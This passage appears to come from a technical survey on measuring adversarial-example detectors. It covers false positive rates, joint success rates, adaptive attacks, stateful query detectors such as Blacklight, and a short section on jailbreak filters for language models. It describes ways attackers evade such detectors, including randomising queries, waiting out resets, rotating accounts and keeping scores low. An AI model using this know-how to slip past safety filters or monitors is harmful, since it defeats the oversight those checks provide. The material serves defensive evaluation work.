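To set a threshold, a developer computes the score on ordinary images not used to build the detector, then picks the value at which the share of images scoring higher equals the desired false positive rate. Yun and colleagues did this for a 5% rate with 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10, and measured 5.58% on another 5,000. When they set the threshold with only 100 images, the measured rate varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Very low rates need more images. Under their rule, no usable threshold can guarantee a false positive rate of 0.1% with fewer than 999 images.

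A threshold keeps its false positive rate only while ordinary inputs stay the same. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate, then changed the images in harmless ways. Changes in brightness and contrast made little difference, but random noise raised the rate to 35.0% and pixelation raised it to 78.8%. Choosing a new threshold for each kind of image brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. Noisy and pixelated images needed a much higher threshold, which can only let more attacks through.

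### When attacks are rare

Even with a low false positive rate, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacks and 5% of ordinary inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are real.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, less than a fiftieth of its current value, for half of the alarms to be real. Even so, a flagged input is 19 times as likely to be an attack as an input chosen at random, which may be enough to justify a slower second check but not to block a customer.

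Published tests can hide this problem because they usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Half of the inputs in Sterneck and colleagues' test sets were adversarial. With that mixture, 95% of the alarms in the example would be real. Accuracy is also misleading when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Sterneck and colleagues prefer AUC to accuracy because it reflects both the detection rate and the false positive rate. But AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it can't show what share of alarms will be real.

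Yun and colleagues' results for the fast gradient sign method show the trade-off on a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier attacked at 8/255. An ordinary image counts as handled correctly if the classifier gets it right and the detector doesn't flag it, and an attacked image counts if the classifier gets it right or the detector flags it. The middle column adds the share of alarms that would be real if one input in 1,000 were an attack.

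| False positive rate | Detection rate | Real alarms | Ordinary images handled correctly | Attacked images handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 5.5% | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 1.7% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 95.4% | 0.9% | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| 25% | 99.3% | 0.4% | 71.7% | 99.6% |

The best threshold depends on how common attacks are. If a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, the system handles a share $(1-p)\,C+p\,R$ of all inputs correctly, where $C$ and $R$ are the figures in the last two columns. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, the 1% setting is best, handling 91.75% of inputs correctly. The 5% setting becomes better than the 1% setting once attacks make up about 14% of inputs. This calculation treats a false alarm as exactly as bad as a missed attack, which is inappropriate for most real systems.

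When nobody knows how common attacks are, Yun and colleagues suggest choosing the setting with the highest product $C\times R$, because the system's accuracy can't fall below that product. This selects the 10% setting, which guarantees 82.3% accuracy. But accuracy is a weighted average of $C$ and $R$, so it also can't fall below the smaller of the two, which is always at least as high as the product. Choosing the setting where the smaller value is highest selects the 5% setting and guarantees 88.5%. Both guarantees cover only the attack in the table.

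### Scoring the detector together with the classifier

An attack defeats a system with a detector only if it changes the answer and goes unflagged. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, object that earlier work measured these two things separately. They propose a single score:

$$\text{joint success rate}=\frac{\text{attacks that change the prediction and go unflagged}}{\text{all inputs attacked}}$$

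Suppose someone attacks 1,000 images and changes the prediction on 600 of them. If the detector flags 500 of those 600, the other 100 attacks succeed without being flagged, so the joint success rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The attack success rate alone, 60%, would make the system look much weaker. The share of successful attacks that go unflagged is 17%, but this leaves out the 400 attacks that failed to change the classifier's prediction.

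The joint success rate depends on the threshold, so it also needs a false positive rate next to it. Malinin and Gales report it at the threshold where the two are equal. A joint success rate of 15% therefore means that the system also rejects 15% of ordinary inputs. This makes models easy to compare, but the threshold depends on the attack, and a defender who has to set it in advance doesn't know which attack will come. (Readers of the paper also need to know that "positive" there means a natural input, so its "false positives" are attacks that get through.)

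Their detector flags inputs on which the model is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, iterative attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector had joint success rates above 90% against an ordinary network. A rate above 50% at this threshold means the network was generally more certain about attacked images than natural ones, so flagging the most certain images would have worked better. Their best model, which they trained to be uncertain about unfamiliar and adversarial images, kept the rate to 15% or less.

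Lorenz and colleagues use a similar measure, the attack success rate under detection. They multiply the attack success rate by the miss rate, which is the share of adversarial images that the detector does not flag. The table gives results for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the detector that uses only the image.

| Perturbation budget (ℓ∞) | Attack success | Miss rate | Success under detection |
|---|---|---|---|
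| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 5.8% |

Larger perturbations fool the classifier more often but are easier to detect, so the attacker does best at 1/255. An attacker allowed to change pixels by up to 8/255 can choose to change them by only 1/255, so the 0% in the top row isn't the result of the best attack within that budget. Testing a detector only at the full budget can make it look much better than it is.

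Lorenz and colleagues describe the result at 8/255 as a detection accuracy of 100%, but don't report false positive rates. They do report F1 scores, which combine hits, misses and false alarms:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}$$

At 8/255 the F1 score is 98.2%. If the detector missed no attacks, the shortfall from 100% is due to false alarms. At 1/255 the F1 score is 70.8%. If the test contained equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, the detector would have flagged about 41% of the ordinary ones. The 11.3% success rate would then come with a false positive rate too high for most systems.

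### When multiplying is valid

If the miss rate covers only successful attacks, multiplying it by the attack success rate gives the joint success rate, which is the share of attacks that change the prediction and escape detection. For example, if 60% of attacks change the prediction and the detector misses one sixth of those, the joint success rate is 10%. Eniser and colleagues discard every attacked image that the network still classifies correctly before they test the detector, so their detection rates are suitable for this calculation.

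If the miss rate covers failed attacks too, multiplying it by the attack success rate gives the correct joint success rate only when the detector is equally likely to miss successful and failed attacks. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks change the prediction and the detector misses 20 of the 100. The product is 10%, but the true joint success rate could be anything from 0% to 20%, because the 20 missed attacks could all be successful ones or all be failed ones.

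Yun and colleagues measured the error for three adversarially trained classifiers combined with their detector. The two columns on the right give the share of attacks that the system withstands, either because the classifier answers correctly or because the detector flags the attack. The predicted column is based on the assumption that the detector flags successful and failed attacks equally often.

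| Classifier's own robust accuracy | Detection rate | Predicted for the system | Measured for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 72.1% | 74.0% | 77.4% |
| 12.7% | 63.7% | 68.3% | 74.6% |
| 55.9% | 73.0% | 88.1% | 83.1% |

The prediction is off by 3 to 6 percentage points, too low for the two weaker classifiers and too high for the strongest. For the strongest, the measured joint success rate is 16.9%, compared with a predicted 11.9%. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 82% of the attacks that failed but only 62% of those that succeeded. Many of the images it flagged were ones the classifier would have got right anyway.

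Joint figures from different papers may also have different denominators. Malinin and Gales divide by all the inputs attacked. In their tests with adaptive attacks, Yun and colleagues divide by only the images that the classifier got right before the attack. They call the share of these on which the system withstands the attack its robust accuracy. Unlike the robust accuracy of a classifier alone, this share includes flagged attacks as successes for the defender and excludes images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

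### Attackers who know about the detector

Eniser and colleagues use the term "static" for an attacker who is unaware of the detector. Many detectors with excellent results against static attackers have failed against adaptive ones. Tramèr cites work from 2017 in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and a 2020 paper in which he, Carlini and colleagues broke more.

At a 5% false positive rate and a budget of 8/255, Yun and colleagues' detector flagged 99.3% of static PGD attacks on the 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. But when they used an adaptive form of PGD, the system's robust accuracy fell to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the attack's settings. The adaptive attack therefore succeeded on more than three quarters of the images that the classifier had originally got right. These figures are averages of five runs, and for one setting the standard deviation between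 runs was 8 points.

Accepting more false alarms raised robust accuracy from 44–54% at a 25% false positive rate to 69–75% at a 50% rate, but at the higher rate the system rejects half of all ordinary images.

The choice of adaptive attack also matters. A different adaptive attack in the same paper left the system with a robust accuracy of 33.7% at a 5% false positive rate. If Yun and colleagues had used only that attack, they would have overestimated the system's robustness by at least 10 points.

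When they put the same detector on an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy at a 5% false positive rate was 93.3% to 93.6%, compared with 21% to 23% for the original classifier. Only the classifier changed between the two tests, so the detector can't be credited with the whole improvement. The results don't include the new classifier's robust accuracy without the detector, so the detector's contribution is unknown.

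Much of the robust accuracy seems to come from the classifier. Raising the false positive rate from 5% to 50% added about 50 points to robust accuracy with the ordinary classifier but less than 4 points with the adversarially trained one. The 93% figure may also be unusually high, since the three adversarially trained classifiers in the earlier table reached only 75% to 83% with the detector, again under an adaptive attack.

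Yun and colleagues state several limits to their results. They say the detector has substantial difficulty on its own when the false-positive rate is kept low, and that it offers no proof of safety. They tried a few adaptive attacks, but not stronger optimisation, repeated restarts or attacks that query the detector, which they leave for later work. Robust accuracy was 97.6% under a black-box attack, but that attack saw only the classifier's outputs and did not try to evade the detector. They also tested only certain types of image classifier.

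Malinin and Gales also tested adaptive attacks, which reached the attacker's chosen class almost every time on an ordinary network but only about 40% to 45% of the time on the networks trained to report uncertainty. They conclude that, with suitable measures of uncertainty, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern", but they also call for tests with stronger attacks. That conclusion is harder to accept than the call for stronger tests, because later attacks have often overturned such results.

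### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Detecting adversarial examples is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than researchers have often assumed. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to flag an input, without finding its correct label. But Tramèr proved that any detector robust at distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2, although running that classifier may be impractical.

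Here, "detector" means the whole system, which either labels an input or flags it. The detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance ε if it labels $x$ correctly without flagging it and, for every altered image within ε of $x$, either labels that image correctly or flags it. The classifier works as follows on an image $\hat x$ that an attacker may have altered.

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
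2. If it flags $\hat x$, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the detector doesn't flag.
3. Return the detector's label for that image. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose the attacker started from $x$ and moved it by at most ε/2. If the detector gives $\hat x$ a label, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is well within ε of $x$. If the detector flags $\hat x$, the search is certain to find an unflagged image, because $x$ itself is unflagged and lies within ε/2. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but

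$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so the detector must label $x'$ correctly too. The classifier therefore gives the right answer in every case.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. The receiver can correct only one flipped digit, by choosing the nearest valid word, so detection works at twice the distance of correction.

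Step 2 makes this classifier impractical to run, because searching every image in a region is intractable for a neural network. But the construction uses the detector unchanged and needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that this matters because data, rather than computing power, seems to limit the robustness of current classifiers. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, described in the previous section, also suggests that data is the limit.

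Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector flags any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2. It may also be impractical to run, and it can wrongly flag ordinary images on which the classifier isn't robust.

### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr used the result to check the claims for 14 published detectors. Many of their developers had reported only false positive and miss rates, so he calculated a minimum for the robustness they were claiming:

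$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\;\ge\;1-(\text{false positive rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{ordinary error rate})$$

For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%. Subtracting them from 100% gives a claimed robust accuracy of at least 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 4. This implies that a classifier can reach 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. The claimed accuracy could be higher than 56%, because the subtraction may count the same image as an error more than once.

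The table gives six of his comparisons.

| Data | Norm and ε for the detector | Claimed for the detector at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors (all but those in the third and sixth rows), at least one claim implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough in classification. The claim for one MNIST detector was at least 74% for perturbations of up to 8.9 in ℓ2, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace the image with one of a different digit.

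This doesn't prove that the claims were false. Robust classifiers that are too slow to run might exist, and a detector's developers could have found one by accident. Tramèr considers this unlikely, mainly because most of the developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks and then treated the result as covering every attack. Classifiers have also improved since the comparison was made in 2022, so some of the gaps would be smaller today.

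Provably robust detectors show no such gap. The best one in the comparison had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best provably robust classifier had 39% at 4/255. When both distances were doubled, the best detector had 32% at 16/255 and the best classifier had 33% at 8/255. These results are about what the theorem predicts if detection has no advantage beyond the doubled distance.

The same check is useful for newer detectors. Against static PGD at 8/255, Yun and colleagues' detector had a 5% false positive rate and a 0.7% miss rate, and the classifier had an ordinary error rate of 7.5%. If these rates held for every attack, the system's robust accuracy would be at least 87%, which would imply that a classifier with 87% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79%. This gap would have been a reason to doubt the static result, and Yun and colleagues'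 adaptive test did reduce robust accuracy to about 21%.

### Filters for language models

The prompt filters described in the previous section, *GradSafe* and *Gradient Cuff*, are also detectors. They are meant to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer it should refuse. A jailbreak succeeds only if the filter lets it through and the model then gives the harmful answer.

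False alarms are a particular problem for jailbreak filters because nearly all prompts are harmless. Suppose a filter flags 95% of jailbreaks and 1% of harmless prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak. Out of a million prompts, it flags 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and about 10,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of the prompts it flags are jailbreaks.

Multiplying can mislead here as well, because a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to pass the filter may also be more likely to fool the model. Suppose the model alone refuses 80% of jailbreaks and the filter misses 5%. Multiplying gives a joint success rate of 1%, but if every jailbreak that the filter misses also fools the model, the rate is 5%. The filter and the model therefore have to be tested together.

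Tramèr's theorem isn't a useful check on such filters. It compares a detector at distance ε with a classifier at ε/2, so it requires a limit on how far the attacker can change the input, whereas someone writing a jailbreak can replace the whole prompt.

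## Detection time: how soon a defence raises the alarm

A detector can flag 99% of attacks and still raise the alarm after the attacker has finished. "Detection time" can mean three quantities, which matter against different threats.

- The computing time that a detector adds to each input matters whatever the attack, because ordinary inputs have to wait too. It determines, for instance, whether a car can run the detector between two camera frames.
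- The number of queries an attacker makes before the detector flags one matters against black-box attackers.
- The delay between the start of an attack and the alarm matters when harm builds up over a stream of inputs, as when someone tampers with a camera feed.

An attacker who prepares an adversarial example offline and submits it once gives the defender only one chance to flag it. The detection rate then matters most, but the detector must also finish before the system acts on the classifier's answer.

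### Computing time per input

Yun and colleagues report how many arithmetic operations and parameters (the numbers a network learns and stores) their detector needs. On the 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 1.7 million parameters, the detector adds 2.6 million parameters and needs 0.49 billion operations. An earlier detector called LNG, which compares each image with a graph of stored examples, needs fewer operations (0.29 billion) but more memory, because it adds 8.3 million parameters.

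How much computation a detector adds, relative to the classifier's own, also depends on the classifier. Some detectors rely on a large pretrained network, and the smallest one in Yun and colleagues' comparison has 31 times as many parameters as a small MobileNet classifier but only 3.2 times as many as a larger RepVGG. Parameter counts also leave out repeated passes through the same network. Yun and colleagues' detector runs the classifier again on each altered copy of the image, so four copies require four extra passes, although one copy gave almost the same AUC.

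*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports times for a detector that compares each new image with earlier ones. Comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million others took 23 minutes, using five threads on a six-core Intel Xeon server. The detector instead reduces each image to a short fingerprint. On an Intel i7 desktop with 64 GB of memory, it searched 100,000 stored fingerprints in a few milliseconds per query. The ratio of these times isn't the speed-up, because the machines and the numbers of stored images differ. The shorter time also covers only the search, since Li and colleagues treat the time needed to compute a fingerprint as negligible.

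A detection time of 2 milliseconds is hard to interpret on its own. It triples the response time of a classifier that takes 1 millisecond, but adds only 2% to one that takes 100. If the detector and the classifier run in parallel, it may add nothing. Batch size also affects the figure. If a graphics processor checks one image in 5 milliseconds and a batch of 100 in 20, the batch takes 0.2 milliseconds per image, but each image still waits 20 milliseconds, plus the time needed to collect the batch. A useful report gives the hardware, the batch size, the classifier's own time on the same machine and the steps included in the measurement.

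A detector can reduce the total energy a system uses. Sterneck and colleagues attach theirs to an intermediate layer, and the later layers don't run on a flagged image. Suppose the classifier uses 100 units of energy per image, 30 before the detector, and the detector uses 5. An unflagged image then uses 105 units and a flagged one 35, so the system saves energy if it flags more than about 7% of images. If attacks were rare and the false positive rate were 5%, it would flag too few images to save energy. Sterneck and colleagues report savings at several proportions of adversarial images, but their network with the detector also used lower-precision numbers, which saves energy by itself.

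### Stateful detection

Many of the queries in a black-box search are not yet adversarial examples. *AdvQDet* (2024) points out that most detectors that examine single inputs target white-box attacks and can't detect these intermediate queries. But the queries resemble one another, because the attacker keeps making small changes to the same image.

A stateful defence stores recent queries and flags a new one that is too similar to them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual components: a classifier, a feature extractor that summarises each query, a store of past queries and a similarity threshold. When a query's similarity to a stored one crosses the threshold, the defence can reject the query or ban the account.

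Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this approach for adversarial examples. Their detector works as follows.

1. A neural network turns each query into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
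3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query, clears the account's record and cancels the account.

The threshold is set so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if they were submitted in random order. The detector can't flag anything until an account has made about 50 queries. Comparing each query with fewer earlier ones would allow faster alarms, but would require a stricter threshold to keep the same false positive rate.

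Chen and colleagues tested the detector with two attacks that use only the predicted label. NES, which estimates gradients from many nearby queries, needed an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 flags. The Boundary attack, which starts from an image of the class the attacker wants and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 flags. Both attacks triggered roughly one flag per 51 queries, which is about the fastest possible rate when the record of queries is emptied after each flag.

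Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the experiment let them continue after each flag. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the defence by how many accounts the attacker would need. An attacker who opened a new account after every 50 queries might never trigger a flag, but would need 295 accounts to make 14,720 queries, about as many as when flagged accounts are banned.

They also tried to evade their own detector by altering each query so that it looked different to the detector but kept its label. The best version used a trained network to alter the queries. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 flags in an average of 13,400 queries, or one per 138.

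An attacker who wants to keep a single account has to clear the detector's stored queries before each of those 97 flags, either by waiting or by paying for extra queries. If the detector stores queries for 100 hours, the waiting would take over a year. If it stores the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones with random images. At the 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand queries, this would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500.

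The time 51 queries take depends on how fast the attacker sends them. At 1,800 queries a minute, the limit on Google's image service when Chen and colleagues wrote, they take 1.7 seconds. If the attacker sends one query every three hours, a 100-hour record never holds more than about 33 queries, so the detector never raises an alarm.

An immediate ban also shows the attacker which query the detector found too similar. Chen and colleagues suggest cancelling accounts only at certain query counts, each 10% higher than the last. This gives the attacker at most 10% more queries per account, which lowers the number of accounts they need from 97 to about 88.

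### Blacklight

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to flag attacks sooner and to keep flagging them when the attacker changes accounts. Blacklight builds and compares fingerprints in four steps.

1. Round the pixel values to a few coarse levels, which removes very small changes.
2. Slide a window along the image and compute a hash of the values at each position. A hash is a random-looking code that changes completely if any value in the window changes.
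3. Sort the hashes and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
4. Flag the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one earlier query, from any account.

A small change to an image affects only some of the windows, so most of the fingerprint usually stays the same. The hashes also include a secret random value, so attackers can't compute the fingerprints themselves.

Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. The attacks they used included ECO, which searches for a good combination of pixel changes without estimating gradients, and HopSkipJump, which adds gradient estimates to the Boundary attack. Coverage is the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags.

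| Attack | Queries to first flag, 2019 detector | Queries to first flag, Blacklight | Coverage, 2019 detector | Coverage, Blacklight | Median attack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with class scores | 52 | 2 | 1.8% | 98.4% | 1,961 |
| NES, label only | 52 | 2 | 1.3% | 98.4% | 6,447 |
| Boundary | 54 | 28 | 1.0% | 68.8% | 2,076 |
| ECO | 53 | 2 | 1.8% | 99.6% | 760 |
| HopSkipJump | 52 | 6 | 1.7% | 96.4% | 957 |

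Blacklight flagged every attack before it succeeded, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The 2019 detector's coverage is low largely because it clears its record after each flag, which limits it to one flag per 51 queries, or just under 2%. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) applies the same kind of detector to attackers who repurpose a model for another task, and introduces a separate detection coefficient because of this limit.

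When Blacklight rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector, 78% to 100% of persistent attackers succeeded. But this comparison assumes the attacker has unlimited accounts, while the 2019 detector relies on each new account costing something.

An early first flag is less useful against a very short attack. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only some of the queries from recorded attacks. When they kept 50 queries, Blacklight caught at least 89% of each kind of attack. When they kept 10, it caught 48% of Boundary attacks and 31% of label-only NES attacks. Neither detector can catch an attacker who finds an adversarial example on a substitute model without querying the target.

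Attackers can also wait for Blacklight to clear its database, which it does regularly to save space. HopSkipJump, the fastest attack in this test, needed an average of 1,092 resets when it paused after each rejection. That takes three years with daily resets, but about 45 days with hourly ones.

### Stateful detection in 2026

These results don't hold for all newer attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still treats Blacklight as a state-of-the-art defence, but proposes an attack that Blacklight failed to flag in any run. The attack randomises its queries so that their fingerprints don't match. Blacklight flagged 95% to 100% of the runs of competing attacks, so it remains useful against attackers who don't vary their queries in this way.

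*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also reports that known attacks bypass Blacklight, and that both Blacklight and the 2019 detector may flag harmless images that look alike, such as stills from a security camera. Both detectors' published false positive rates were measured on standard image collections, where most pictures are unrelated, so a camera operator could see a much higher rate.

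The same paper describes an alternative called boundary detection, which flags accounts that submit many images whose top two classes have nearly equal probabilities. The images don't have to resemble each other. But an attacker who has reached the decision boundary is probably close to success, so the alarm may come late.

### From a flag rate to a number of queries

Suppose a detector flags each attack query with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The number of queries up to the first flag then follows a geometric distribution, with a mean of 1/0.01 = 100. The probability that an attack of $n$ queries escapes is

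$$(1-0.01)^n.$$

The chance that an attack goes unflagged is about 0.7% over 500 queries, but 61% over 50. The median detection time is 69 queries, well below the mean of 100, because a few attacks run for a long time before the defence flags them.

If the same detector wrongly flags 0.01% of ordinary queries, an honest user who makes 500 queries has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm, since rejecting a query does much less harm than cancelling an account.

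The calculation assumes that each query is flagged independently, which is doubtful for a real attack because its queries are so similar. Suppose the detector flags 2% of the queries in half of all attacks and none in the other half. The average flag rate is still 1%, but the chance that an attack escapes detection for 500 queries rises from 0.7% to 50%. A developer therefore needs to measure how often complete attacks escape instead of calculating it from the average flag rate.

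### Alarm delay on a stream

In network security, "detection time" can mean the delay between the start of an attack and its discovery. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes a version for infected computers that scan the internet for new victims, measured from the first packet an infected computer sends to the first one a monitoring system observes. If the monitor watches one address in 256 and the computer picks addresses at random, detection takes 256 packets on average. A computer that scans only nearby addresses may never send a packet to an address the monitor watches.

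A detector on a stream can also combine weak evidence from many inputs. The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how suspicious recent inputs have been. Suppose a detector's score has a mean of 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. After each score $z_n$, the test updates the total:

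$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+z_n-0.5)$$

The defence raises an alarm when $S_n$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting 0.5, the midpoint between the two means, makes the total tend to fall on ordinary inputs and rise during an attack. Keeping the total from going below zero prevents a long run of ordinary inputs from building up a negative total that would delay the alarm.

For example, suppose the threshold is 4 and the scores are 0.2, −0.9, 1.4, 0.8, 2.1, 1.3 and 1.5. The total stays at 0 for the first two inputs, then rises to 0.9, 1.2, 2.8, 3.6 and finally 4.6, which triggers the alarm. None of these scores is very unusual, since an ordinary input exceeds even the highest, 2.1, about 1.8% of the time.

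An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of inputs before an alarm, starting from a total of zero:

$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2},\qquad b=h+1.166$$

Δ is the mean score minus 0.5, so it is −0.5 for ordinary inputs and 0.5 during the attack. The last column of the table shows the delay for a detector that tests each input separately and has the same average time between false alarms.

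| Threshold $h$ | Inputs between false alarms | Delay with the cumulative sum | Delay when judging inputs separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8.3 | 25 |
| 5 | 940 | 10.3 | 52 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 16.3 | 500 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 makes false alarms about 57 times rarer but only doubles the delay. At 30 camera frames a second, a threshold of 8 gives a delay of about half a second and a false alarm every 11 minutes. A threshold of about 12.9 would reduce false alarms to one a day, with a delay of 0.9 seconds. These figures assume independent scores, but neighbouring video frames look alike, so one misleading scene could produce a run of high scores and many more false alarms.

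An attacker who knows about the test can delay the alarm by keeping the scores low. If the attack raises the mean score to only 0.25, the total still tends to fall, and the average delay at a threshold of 8 grows from 16 inputs to about 740. The attacker can also delay the alarm by mixing attacked inputs with ordinary ones. With nine ordinary inputs for every attacked one, the total falls by 0.4 per input on average and keeps returning to zero. Both strategies limit what the attacker can do in a given time, but a single adversarial input may be enough to cause harm.

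### Attacks that never trigger an alarm

A mean detection time usually covers only the attacks that the detector caught, just as ART's empirical robustness averages only over successful attacks. For example, if detector A flags 20 of 100 attacks after 5 queries each, and detector B flags all 100 after 40 queries each, A appears eight times as fast even though it misses 80% of the attacks.

The paper on the 2026 attack records the number of queries before the first detection, but Blacklight never flagged that attack, so there is nothing to average. Blacklight flagged the competing attack in 95% of runs, and a mean over those runs would leave out the 5% in which the defence failed.

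Pendleton and colleagues describe a similar pair of measures for blacklists of malicious websites. Reaction time is the delay before a known malicious site goes on the list, and coverage is the share of malicious sites that the list contains. In one study they cite, 15 blacklists together covered 20% of the malicious domains used by several major malware families, so a short reaction time would apply only to those listed domains.

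The remedy is to report the share of all attacks that the detector has flagged by each of several deadlines.

| Deadline | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 queries | 20% | 0% |
| 50 queries | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 queries | 20% | 100% |

Defence A is better only if attacks finish in fewer than 40 queries. The most important deadline is the moment each attack succeeds, which Li and colleagues use for their attack detection rate. An attack that succeeds without being flagged counts as missed at every later deadline.

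Recordings that stop before an attack has succeeded need different treatment, because the detector might have flagged the attack later. Suppose a detector flags 40 of 100 attacks within 50 queries, and the recordings of another 20 end at query 50. The detector flags 10 of the remaining 40 attacks by query 100. Counting the incomplete recordings as missed gives a detection rate of 50%, while dropping them gives 62.5%.

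Survival analysis includes each recording until it ends. After 50 queries, 60% of attacks are unflagged, and of those still being recorded, 75% remain unflagged at query 100. Multiplying the two gives 45% unflagged, so an estimated 55% are detected by query 100. This estimate is valid only if the recordings ended for reasons unrelated to how soon the detector would have flagged the attacks.
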